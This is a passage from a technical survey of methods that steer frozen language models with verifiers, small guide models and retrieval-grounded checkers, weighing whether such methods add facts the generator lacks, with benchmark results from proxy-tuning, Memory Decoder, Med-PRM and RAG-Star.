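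Zhu and Lu assume that no single step changes the score by more than a fixed factor, which excludes a verifier that gives a wrong digit a score of zero. Their results therefore apply to trained models that give graded scores, but not to a program that compares each digit with a register.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

Evidence from mathematics shows how much verifier errors matter in practice. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions without guidance. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. At each step of beam search, the generator wrote eight candidate continuations of each partial solution the search had kept. A problem counted as solved if at least one complete solution was correct.

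Search did better when each method produced only one complete solution. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, search guided by a verifier trained to judge whether each step was correct led by more than 20 percentage points. The lead had disappeared by 16 solutions, and search was about 5 points behind at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, search guided by a verifier trained to estimate the chance of eventual success lost its lead at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

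Search fell furthest behind on the hardest problems, where guidance ought to be most useful. On the hardest level of MATH, DeepSeekMath with the success-estimating verifier led by 7.0 points with one solution but trailed by 23.9 points with 32 solutions. When the researchers left that level out of the training data, the lead with one solution shrank to 1.2 points and the deficit with 32 grew to 32.8 points.

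To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches, depending on the model and benchmark, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still succeed. Independent samples don't have this problem, because no verifier discards them before they are finished.

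The measure favours repeated sampling, though, because it assumes that someone can pick out the one right solution among 32. A system that had to return a single answer would also need a verifier to choose it, and that verifier would make mistakes. But comparing the methods at the same number of complete solutions favours search, which generated roughly eight times as many steps and still did worse.

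*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* aims to reduce the harm from such errors by making the choice of steps more random. The system accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether it is likely to lead to a right answer. The generator proposes at most five candidates per step, and if the system rejects them all, it picks one at random, favouring higher scores. The system generates several solutions independently in this way and takes a majority vote.

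The paper reports that its system has higher average accuracy than the methods it is compared with, including beam search and weighted voting. However, at the standard setting, the system rejected all five candidates in about 46 per cent of steps. The paper's theorem guarantees exact sampling only when the system accepts a candidate, so those steps relied on an approximation.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report a clearer success for guided search. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator on six mathematics benchmarks. With a 14-billion-parameter verifier, best-of-8 averaged 51.0 per cent, while choosing among eight candidates at every step averaged 55.0 per cent.

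Nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where the score rose from 64.2 to 87.5 per cent. Gains and losses on the other five benchmarks almost cancelled out. A perfect selector choosing among eight finished answers would have scored only 82.5 per cent on AMC23, so search seems to have found correct answers to some problems that eight ordinary samples missed.

The result may depend on an unusual feature of this verifier, which reads the later steps of a solution before scoring an earlier one. During search, the generator must therefore turn each of the eight candidates into a full solution before the verifier can score it. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this feature on an early version of their 4-billion-parameter verifier. With access to the later steps, it averaged 50.0 per cent in best-of-8 and 55.0 per cent in guided search. Without them,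 it averaged 47.8 and 48.6 per cent, so search added less than a point.

Reading ahead also uses more tokens. Guided search used about 262,000 tokens per problem, compared with 163,000 for best-of-8, so a comparison with equal token use would give best-of-N about 13 samples instead of eight. Six verifiers from other developers all scored lower when they guided the search than when they chose among finished answers.

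## Small models that steer large ones

A process verifier that accepts or rejects one digit at a time has to wait for the generator to propose the right digit. A small language model can avoid this wait because it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position. A system can use these probabilities to adjust the generator's own before the generator samples a token. A small model used this way is called a guide.

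### Adding a difference of scores

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They pretrain it on a very large body of text, then tune it on a smaller set, for example to follow instructions. Tuning a large model is expensive, so steering borrows the effect from a small one. The usual method needs three models with the same vocabulary: the large generator, a small tuned model (the guide), and the same small model before tuning. At each position, the system adds to the generator's score for each token $v$ the difference between the two small models' scores:

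$$s(v) = s_{\text{large}}(v) + \alpha\left[s_{\text{tuned}}(v) - s_{\text{untuned}}(v)\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ is normally 1. Since softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, this amounts to

$$p(v) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

which is the reweighting formula applied to one token at a time, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward.

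*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table uses invented numbers and allows only three next tokens.

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Steered result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (right) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
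| Beijing | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.09 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The large model gives Paris nine times the probability of Beijing, but it often answers with the year of birth instead of the place. The small model has learned from tuning that the question asks for a place, but it has no information about which city is right. Multiplying the first column by the ratios removes most of the year's probability and leaves the nine-to-one odds of Paris over Beijing unchanged. All the information about the city came from the large model, so this is elicitation.

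The subtraction cancels whatever the two small models share. If the system multiplied the generator's probabilities by the tuned model's alone, the year would keep 25 per cent.

### A guide with facts of its own

The formula lets the guide supply facts as well as format. Suppose the small model was tuned on text that included the register of valves, and at each position in the part number it now gives the correct digit a probability of one half and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The generator and the untuned small model both give every digit a probability of one in ten, so they cancel, and at a weight of 1 the output has exactly the guide's probabilities.

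| Weight α | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 95% |

These probabilities are for a single sample, whereas best-of-N needed about 46,000 samples for a comparable result. The guide changes the whole distribution at each position, so the limit of $\log_2 N$ bits per choice doesn't apply. A guide is itself a language model. With enough weight, it determines the text and can add any fact it can express in its token probabilities.

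A high weight increases the guide's influence whether the guide is right or wrong. It also exaggerates noise, because the ratio between the two small models' probabilities for a token can be very large even when both probabilities are almost zero.

At a weight of 1, the labels "generator" and "guide" are partly a convention. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula's terms can be regrouped as the tuned small model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. On that reading, the large model steers the small one. The sum is the same either way, so the formula alone can't show which model's knowledge the output contains.

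The large model's corrections can also be noisy, because the ratio of the probabilities that the large and small untuned models assign to an improbable token may be very large. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring this ratio for tokens that were unlikely under the small tuned model. The mildest version of this filter cut factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions raised them to about 0.35.

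Size usually limits a guide, since a small model holds only a fraction of a large one's general knowledge, as *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) notes. A guide might add facts if it was trained on private or more recent text, but it seldom will if it was trained on the same public text as its generator.

A guide's design can also limit which scores it can produce. Troshin and colleagues studied guides that score all possible next tokens in a single pass. In a table of these scores, with a row for each context and a column for each next token, the rank (the number of independent patterns) can't exceed the width of the guide's internal state. Approving or blocking particular pairs of first and last names can require one pattern per pair, so a list of arbitrary pairs can exceed the limit. The scores for removing insults or making a review positive needed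 far fewer patterns, under 256 if small errors were allowed. The limit applies to exact scores, so a guide that only has to rank the right surname first can manage with fewer patterns.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues introduced their version of the method, emulated fine-tuning, in October 2023. They wanted to find out which stage of training makes a model factual and which makes it helpful. This method lets a researcher combine pretraining at one size with tuning at another, which ordinary training can't do.

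The experiment compared four systems: a small tuned model, a large tuned model, a large untuned model steered by the difference between the tuned and untuned small models, and a small untuned model steered by the difference between the tuned and untuned large models. The models came from three families, including Llama-2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 180 billion). Each system answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the answers for factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

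Using small-scale tuning to steer the large untuned model closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. Using large-scale tuning to steer the small untuned model did more for helpfulness. So the facts came mostly from the large model's pretraining, and the tuning mostly changed how the model answered.

The same study compared the steered model's next-token distributions with those of the small tuned model alone. They were nearly the same for most tokens but far apart for a few, including the calorie count in an answer about a cup of cauliflower. The small model could therefore draft most of the text while the large one corrected it, which made sampling about 2.5 times faster.

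GPT-4 was an imperfect judge of these facts. Its labels for whether an answer contained any error matched those of crowd workers on only 61 of 100 answers. The researchers closely examined 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77 per cent of them.

### Proxy-tuning

In January 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the same formula on standard benchmarks and called it proxy-tuning. They first used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 to steer the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Averaged over five measures, steering closed 91.1 per cent of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters, and 88.1 per cent at 70 billion.

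Other experiments used guides trained for a single purpose. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter generator. For code, the score is the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Generator alone | Guide alone | Steered generator | Generator tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm), chat guide | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
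| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA), chat guide | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM), chat guide | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM), arithmetic guide | 9.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), trivia guide | 45.2% | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Python functions (CodexEval), code guide | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Data-science code (DS-1000), code guide | 43.9% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

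Results on individual tasks varied widely around the averages. With the chat guide, steering closed about half of the gap on arithmetic and 97 per cent of it on instructions, and it more than closed the gap on truthfulness.

#### Manner and format

The chat guide mostly changed the style of the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Liu and colleagues found that the tokens that gained the most probability typically belonged to phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". On arithmetic, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on average on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct.

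The steered 70-billion model gave truthful answers 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for the directly tuned one. Liu and colleagues suggest that tuning can damage knowledge stored in the weights, which steering does not change. The steered model may also have been more truthful partly because it was more cautious. When they raised the weight $\alpha$ on the 13-billion model from 0.2 to 2, answers became steadily more truthful, but the share that were informative peaked at $\alpha$ = 0.4, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

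*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports the idea that changing only how a model answers can improve its factual accuracy. A single linear layer learned to imitate the effect of tuning on Llama-2 7B, using only the model's scores for its top tokens as input. Attaching the layer recovered much of the benefit of tuning, including some of the improvement on factual questions, and helped the 13-billion-parameter model more than the 7-billion one. The layer doesn't receive the question, so it is poorly suited to storing facts about particular people or dates. Most of the correct answers it brought out were probably already in the models.

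#### Task and domain content

On code, by contrast, the guide alone scored higher than the steered 70-billion-parameter generator on DS-1000, and higher than the steered 13-billion-parameter generator on both tests. The large model's general pretraining added little, so most of the ability in the steered output seems to have come from the guide. But that ability is mainly skill at deriving programs, so these results are weak evidence about whether steering can transfer arbitrary facts from the guide to the output.

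Trivia questions test more directly whether steering adds knowledge, but the result is ambiguous. Steering raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 45.2 to 62.7 per cent. However, the test required an exact match with an accepted answer, and the small model that did the steering had been trained on 88,000 examples of how to phrase one. Some of the extra correct answers may be facts that the large model had previously given in the wrong words. Tuning the large model directly on the same examples raised its score to 63.1 per cent, only 0.4 points higher than steering did.

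The arithmetic test gives a clearer example of a guide passing something arbitrary to a generator. Every solution in the test's training data ends with four hash symbols and then the answer. According to Liu and colleagues, only the guide had seen this convention, yet more than 99.7 per cent of the steered models' solutions followed it. The generator alone was extremely unlikely to produce this token sequence, but steering made it nearly certain. The hash symbols are only formatting, but the same mechanism would work for four digits.

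#### Recent news

A case study with GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, comes closest of these experiments to testing facts held only by the guide. It used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. For each question, the researchers retrieved ten articles, and they continued the pretraining of the guide, Llama-2 7B, on these articles. GPT-3.5's interface revealed only the five most probable tokens, so the system adjusted only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

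Training on the articles raised the small model's own accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. Steering with the difference raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain. Since the articles mostly describe events after GPT-3.5's cut-off, the small model probably supplied some facts. It could supply only a few, because it still got most of the questions wrong after training on articles that the researchers had chosen for those questions. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some newer text during tuning. A small model trained on equally recent but unrelated articles would have been a useful control.

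### Steering by choosing chunks

The score-difference method needs access to the generator's token scores and a shared vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues avoided both requirements in May 2024 with weak-to-strong search, which uses the same two small models to choose among pieces of text that the large model writes. The search works as follows:

1. Start with $W$ copies of the prompt.
2. Let the large model write $K$ continuations of each, every one $L$ tokens long.
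3. Score each resulting text by the logarithm of its probability under the small tuned model minus the same quantity under the untuned model.
4. Keep the $W$ texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all the kept texts are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With $W = 1$ and chunks as long as a whole answer, this is best-of-N. Shorter chunks let the small models intervene more often.

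The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. After adjustment for length, the small guides won only about 10 per cent of these comparisons. Guidance raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. Best-of-N and score-difference steering with the same guides mostly scored between the weak and the strong model. A beam search in which the large model scored its own text brought no obvious improvement, so the extra search alone doesn't explain the gain.

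The guides had learned from human preferences between answers, and the benchmark also measures preference, so they most likely added information about which answers people like. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the method helps on tasks with a definite right answer. It has a weakness with arbitrary facts, because the large model has to write the right chunk before the guides can choose it. If all four digits of the part number fall within one five-token chunk, the search is no more likely to find them than best-of-N with the same number of candidates. Repeated calls to GPT-3.5 were costly, so the chunks for that model were 100 tokens long.

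### Gains above both models

When a combined system beats both of its parts, a sceptic can object that the guide transferred nothing to the output. The guide won 10 per cent of comparisons, so the generator can hardly have reached 37.9 per cent by copying it. On this view, the two models combined strengths that each already had, and the result is not evidence for or against transfer.

A gain from steering a large model with a small one doesn't prove that the small model supplied facts. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large model alone gives Paris a probability of 36 per cent and the small tuned model gives it 45 per cent. Together they give it 81 per cent, although the small model contributed no information about the city.

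But transfer is still possible when the two models together outperform each one alone. Suppose the generator has learned only that the four-digit part number begins with 48, and the guide only that it ends with 27. Each model alone has to guess the other two digits, so it is right once in a hundred attempts. Together they can be right every time, and the guide supplies half of the number's 13.3 bits. "Combination" describes both this case and the other one, but here the output contains a fact that the generator lacked.

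Overall accuracy can't show whether a guide added knowledge or helped the generator use knowledge it already had. Telling these apart requires checking which questions the system newly gets right and whether the generator's weights already held those answers. A low score is also weak evidence that a guide has nothing to add, because a specialist model can fail most of a general test and still contain a fact the generator lacks.

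### Later guides for preferences and reasoning

Much of the later work refines the guide but does not address whether the guide can supply facts. *GenARM* (2024) trains a language model directly as a judge, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. An answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities this model gives its tokens, so each token has its own score and the system needs no second, untuned model. A 7-billion-parameter guide of this kind improved larger generators at every size tested, again as measured by AlpacaEval 2. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the method to several preferences at once, with an adjustable balance between them.

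*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) also uses the score difference, here to make a large model reason at length before it answers. The guide is a small model trained to reason this way and then trained further to correct the large model's errors. An earlier version of the paper tested the method on mathematics problems, whose answers can be worked out from the questions.

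*Proxy OPD* (2026) trains the large model on the small models' tuning signals, so the large model isn't frozen. Small guide models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters each improved Qwen3-8B on every benchmark of mathematics, code and instruction following. The smaller guide produced the higher average on code, so a larger guide isn't always better. None of these benchmarks separately tests facts that were in the guide but not in the large model.

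### Specialist guides

Guiding a large general model with a small one trained on medical, legal or financial text is the most direct test of whether the small model can supply knowledge the large one lacks. The results so far depend heavily on what each study measured.

#### An older clinical model

Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, steered Qwen3-30B with MeLLaMA-13B, an older model with clinical training. They used the difference between MeLLaMA's token scores and those of the Llama-2 model it was built from. Because Qwen and MeLLaMA have different vocabularies, the system converts each of Qwen's 20 most probable tokens to text and looks up the first matching token in the older vocabulary. It then adds the difference for that token to Qwen's score and picks the candidate with the highest total.

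As with any top-k cut-off, a drug name can't appear if its first token isn't among the top 20, whatever the guide's scores. The conversion between vocabularies can also lose information. If the generator's vocabulary contained "482" and "491" as single tokens while the guide's contained only single digits, both would map to "4" and receive the same correction.

Qwen3-30B did better with steering than without it on 8 of 12 measures, mostly by small amounts. The share of outputs that an automatic assessor rated free of risk rose from 63 to 71 per cent for post-surgery treatment plans, but fell from 65 to 57 per cent for summaries of radiology reports. Each figure comes from about 100 samples, so its standard error is nearly 5 points. The paper also reports an average improvement of 41.4 per cent over proxy-tuning, but it applied proxy-tuning to Llama-2-70B, so much of the difference must come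 from Qwen3-30B being a newer model.

In the token analysis, the clinical guide favoured words for assessments, decisions and cautious reporting, while the average shift for diagnoses and other core medical terms was close to zero. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that steering mainly changed how the general model's medical knowledge was expressed. However, an average near zero could hide large shifts in both directions for particular facts, and there are signs that the guide changed content as well as style. In one treatment plan, it changed what to monitor in a forearm graft from "cardiac" to "perfusion" (blood flow), although "perfusion" was already among the generator's top candidates. Most of the tasks also included the relevant patient record in the prompt, so they tested reading documents more than recalling facts.

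#### A small model trained as a memory

The strongest sign of factual content comes from Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*. Their guide learns to imitate a retrieval system, which finds similar passages in a specialist collection and predicts the token that followed in each. After training, the guide no longer needs the collection. The system mixes its probabilities with the generator's:

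$$p(v) = \alpha\, p_{\text{guide}}(v) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{large}}(v)$$

Here the probabilities are added, not multiplied, so the argument that a zero must stay zero doesn't apply. A token with zero probability under the generator still gets a share of its probability under the guide. At $\alpha = 1$, the mixture is the same as the guide's distribution.

In a case study on Wikipedia text, the untuned model gave the surname "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12 per cent in a sentence about the actor Derek Jacobi, while the guide gave it 68.94 per cent. An equal mixture of the two would give it about 35 per cent, a gain of roughly 8 bits over the untuned model. For 1906 as the year HMS Dreadnought was launched, the probabilities were 1.57 and 98.65 per cent. The Wikipedia experiments used small, old GPT-2 models, and a current large model would very likely supply both facts without the guide.

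Cao and colleagues tested a guide with half a billion parameters and generators of up to 72 billion on specialist text: clinical notes, financial news from 2024 and Canadian refugee decisions. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses from at each position, so lower is better.

| Generator | Average perplexity alone | Average perplexity with the guide |
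|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.30 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.58 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.85 | 3.46 |

With the guide, a generator 144 times larger was only slightly better, so on this text the guide supplied most of the predictive power. On financial news, the guide reduced the largest generator's loss by about one bit per token. Some of that gain surely comes from facts, such as the names of companies and events. But clinical notes and legal decisions are full of stock phrases, and predicting those lowers perplexity just as predicting facts does. The study's other tests were classification tasks on sentiment, topic and whether one sentence follows from another. Cao and colleagues didn't ask the combined systems factual questions whose answers only the guide had seen.

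*Deep Fusion Memory* (2026) moves the specialist memory from the output probabilities into the layers of a frozen Qwen3 model, and its experiments include question answering as well as code, mathematics and law. For the specialist subjects, it removes training documents whose text exactly matches benchmark items, which makes it less likely that the memory contains the test. But this filtering doesn't show which facts the frozen model already held.

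A fairly simple experiment is missing from the work on steering by token probabilities. Researchers could train a guide on a register of invented part numbers, withhold it from the generator, and ask the combined system to write out the numbers. The news study used real events and gave its guide only four letters to choose from, and the specialist studies measured wording, classification or perplexity.

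## Verifiers that consult documents

A retrieval-grounded verifier checks the generator's text against documents that it searches for or receives. It is the clearest candidate for injection because it can use facts from those documents, whereas a small guide model can supply only the facts it learned in training. But an experiment with such a verifier shows injection only if the generator didn't have the same document in its prompt. It also matters whether the verifier returned only a score or passed on some of the document's text.

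### From a question to a score

Suppose the generator answers that the valve's part number is 4912. The verifier has to form a query, retrieve passages, judge whether they support the answer, and return a score. It can make a mistake at each step.

Verifiers often build the search query from both the question and the generator's answer. Including the answer helps find passages about the exact claim, but a wrong answer can bring up misleading passages. A search for "valve 4912" might return the register's entry for a different valve that has that number, and a verifier that doesn't check which valve the entry describes would count it as support.

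Retrieval can fail because the collection lacks the right passage, or because the passage ranks too low. Even a passage that ranks well may not fit into the verifier's input. Med-PRM, a medical verifier, fetches 100 passages from each of four collections and keeps the best 32, but then uses only as many as fit into 3,072 tokens.

A verifier can judge answers too strictly or too leniently. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), whose *C-MIG* method trains models to diagnose patients from retrieved documents, point out that word-for-word matching gives no credit for "allergic sinusitis" when the reference answer is "allergic rhinitis". A more lenient judge would give credit, but it might also accept a wrong diagnosis with a similar name. Any such judge checks whether an answer agrees with a passage, so it will accept a false answer that agrees with a false passage.

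Most of the information is lost in the last step, when the verifier reduces the register's entry to a score. The entry contains all 13.3 bits of the part number, but a score that rejects 4912 rules out only one of 10,000 possible numbers, which is about 0.00014 bits.

### A passage the generator has already read

*KCTS* (October 2023), an early system of this kind, shows why the contents of the generator's prompt matter. To keep a frozen model faithful to a given reference passage, Choi, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether a response is grounded, meaning that the passage supports it.

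A classifier of finished responses can't guide a model token by token, so they also trained a token-level version called RIPA, short for Reward Inflection Point Approximation. Its training labels are 1 for every token before the first unsupported one and 0 from that one on. Earlier methods gave every token the label of the whole response, or cut responses off at random points and kept the label, which taught the classifier to penalise harmless words that came before the error.

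Choi and colleagues made the unsupported examples automatically. For some, they paired a good response with an unrelated passage. For others, they cut a response short, swapped the passage and had a language model finish the text at a high temperature. They labelled everything the model added as unsupported, though some of it was supported. An automatic groundedness score for the dialogue examples fell only from 0.95 to 0.63.

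KCTS combines RIPA with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations and spends more effort on those that have scored well. To choose each token, it works as follows:

1. Start from the text so far and move down the tree of continuations explored already, at each point taking the token $s$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_s}$$

2. At the end of the branch, add the generator's 50 most probable next tokens as new branches.
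3. Score the branch with RIPA, without writing the rest of the response.
4. Use the score to update the averages of all tokens along the branch.
5. After 50 rounds, output the first token that the search visited most often.

Here $\bar V(s)$ is the average groundedness score found through token $s$, $P(s)$ is the generator's probability for $s$, $n_s$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N$ is the number of visits to the point before $s$. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours probable tokens that it has rarely tried.

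The main generator was Flan-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, KCTS raised an automatic groundedness score from 75.7 to 91.8 out of 100. The average mark from human raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rose from 1.95 to 2.37 out of 3. The token labels seem to have mattered more than the search. With a classifier trained on randomly cut responses, tree search scored 83.9, barely above the 83.5 of a simpler method that reweights one token at a time. With RIPA's token labels, the simpler method reached 87.9. Much of the gain remained when KCTS controlled only the first five tokens and the generator wrote the rest alone, which scored 85.9.

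None of this shows injection, because in the experiments the generator's prompt contained the passage and an instruction to use it. The verifier therefore had no information about the topic that the generator lacked, apart from whatever it had picked up in training. The paper's equations don't reflect this setup, since they multiply the generator's probability for a response, given the conversation alone, by a groundedness score that depends on the passage. The verifier made a weak reader use a text already in its prompt. ChatGPT, a stronger reader, scored 96.2 with the passage in its prompt and no verifier.

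The passages also came with the dataset, so KCTS didn't test the query or the retrieval. The classifier could still miss unsupported claims. For example, the system was asked whether fish protein powder smells and tastes good, and was given a passage about its sanitary processing. It replied that the powder "has a good taste".

### Checking medical reasoning step by step

In *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), only the verifier receives documents. The generator receives a medical question and writes a solution in steps. The verifier receives the question, the solution and passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and two other medical collections, and estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the lowest of these probabilities.

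One example concerns a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. In one reasoning step, the generator named a blockage of the baby's urethra as a possible cause. A retrieved passage stated that this blockage leads to too little fluid, and the verifier's scores dropped sharply from that step on. A process verifier without documents gave the same step a fairly high score.

The table gives accuracy on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from American medical licensing exams. Each generator has 8 billion parameters and wrote 64 solutions per question. UltraMedical and Meerkat are medical models.

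| Generator | Average single answer | Majority vote | Best-of-64 | Vote weighted by Med-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.8% | 74.9% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 67.5% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 79.9% |
| Meerkat 8B | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 80.4% |

About two-thirds of the total gain came from the majority vote alone. Med-PRM's scores added another 3.4 to 4.3 points.

The documents can account for only some of those points, because the verifier had other advantages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model, produced its training labels by judging each step with access to the documents and the correct answer. Most of the training questions came from MedQA's training set, so the verifier could have learned medical facts and exam patterns that it would use even without a search.

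Yun and colleagues also trained a version without retrieval. It beat verifiers trained the conventional way, on steps labelled by whether they can lead to the right answer, but did worse than the full version. They present this comparison as a graph and give no figures for the version without retrieval. Averaged over seven benchmarks with Llama as the generator, best-of-64 scored 72.4 per cent with the full Med-PRM and 69.0 per cent with the better of the two conventional verifiers. If the version without retrieval fell between them, the documents added less than 3.4 points. That difference isn't purely due to retrieval, since the two versions were also trained differently.

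Yun and colleagues found smaller gains on knowledge-centred sets such as MedMCQA than on complex clinical cases. With Llama, best-of-64 on MedMCQA scored the same as a majority vote, 63.4 per cent, though the weighted vote reached 66.4. If the verifier mainly supplied missing facts, the gains should have been largest on questions that test recall, so it seems to have helped mostly by catching bad reasoning. It probably also added some knowledge, as in the amniotic fluid example, but the results don't show how much.

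Multiple-choice questions also make injection look easier than it is, because the question supplies the candidates and picking the right one of four takes at most two bits of information. Open-ended diagnosis is a harder test. On cases based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Llama alone was right 35.8 per cent of the time, a majority vote 49.2 per cent and best-of-64 with Med-PRM 57.5 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 120 cases, so Med-PRM's lead over the majority vote is probably about ten cases. The lead shrank to about five with weighted voting.

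#### What medical verifiers miss

The usefulness of a verifier's scores depends on how well it finds errors. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 6,500 medical questions, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one with deliberate errors. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians helped check the labels. Verifiers had to mark each step right or wrong from the question and the reasoning, without documents.

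The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 per cent, the highest of 20 general and medical models that received only instructions. The open models averaged about 54 per cent. UltraMedical and Meerkat, two of the generators in the Med-PRM experiments, found only 43 and 38 per cent of the wrong steps. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on similar examples, scored 86.6 per cent, so specific training helped more than size on this task.

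Even the trained verifier missed nearly half of the omitted necessary steps and about a third of the omitted safety checks. Documents may not help much with these errors, because a missing allergy check leaves no claim for the verifier to compare with a guideline. To detect the omission, the verifier would have to retrieve the guideline for the whole situation and determine what it requires.

In one of the benchmark's examples, the reasoning includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis. A verifier that compared only the final answer with a reference would accept this reasoning, while a verifier that checked each step against the patient's record could reject it. Checking the steps against a medical textbook would not expose the error, because the result is plausible in general and false only for this patient.

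### Scores and replacements

Documents can also guide a search over the questions that a model asks itself. Pan and colleagues mention ReasonRAG, which uses tree search to score the steps of a model that retrieves as it reasons. *RAG-Star* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies tree search to questions that need several facts, such as when the director of a certain film was born. The frozen generator breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each without documents. For each smaller question, the verifier retrieves five Wikipedia passages and scores the answer 3 if they agree with it, 2 if they contradict it and 1 if they don't settle it. The score becomes 0 if the smaller question doesn't follow logically from the earlier ones.

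When the passages contradict an answer, RAG-Star's verifier replaces it with one taken from the passages, and the generator continues its reasoning from the replacement. This is why a contradicted answer scores higher than an unsettled one. Besides scoring answers, the verifier therefore supplies some facts to the generator directly, and in those cases the limits on choosing among candidates don't apply.

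Jiang and colleagues also tested the more common approach of putting the passages in the generator's prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o's output contained the right answer on 100 questions from each of four sets. The RAG-Star figures are for a version with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 47% | 42% | 19% | 73% |
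| No documents, step-by-step reasoning | 49% | 55% | 27% | 79% |
| Passages in the prompt, one search | 57% | 26% | 18% | 62% |
| Passages in the prompt, a search for each smaller question | 59% | 24% | 26% | 74% |
| RAG-Star | 57% | 63% | 40% | 81% |

RAG-Star did much better than either prompt method on two of the sets and no better on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA, GPT-4o did worse with passages in its prompt than with no documents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text distracted the model or conflicted with what it had learned.

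The comparison favors RAG-Star because it could explore the tree up to 50 times per question, while the prompt methods used far less computation. With 100 questions, each figure also has a standard error of up to 5 points.

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on a sample of StrategyQA, whose answers are yes or no. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 84 per cent, compared with 78 without the retrieved passages and 77 with the passages but without replacements. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 75, 67 and 70 respectively. When the verifier could not correct answers, scores based on documents therefore did not measurably help GPT-4o and perhaps helped Llama a little.

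This test may underestimate how much scoring alone helps, though. If the scores stayed the same when the replacements stopped, the system still ranked answers that the passages contradicted above answers that they neither supported nor contradicted. A verifier designed only to score would rank contradicted answers last.

### The same passage in two places

In the valve example, a single line of the register can go either into the generator's prompt or to a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The table compares these two uses, assuming that the verifier reads the line correctly and that the generator can copy from its prompt.

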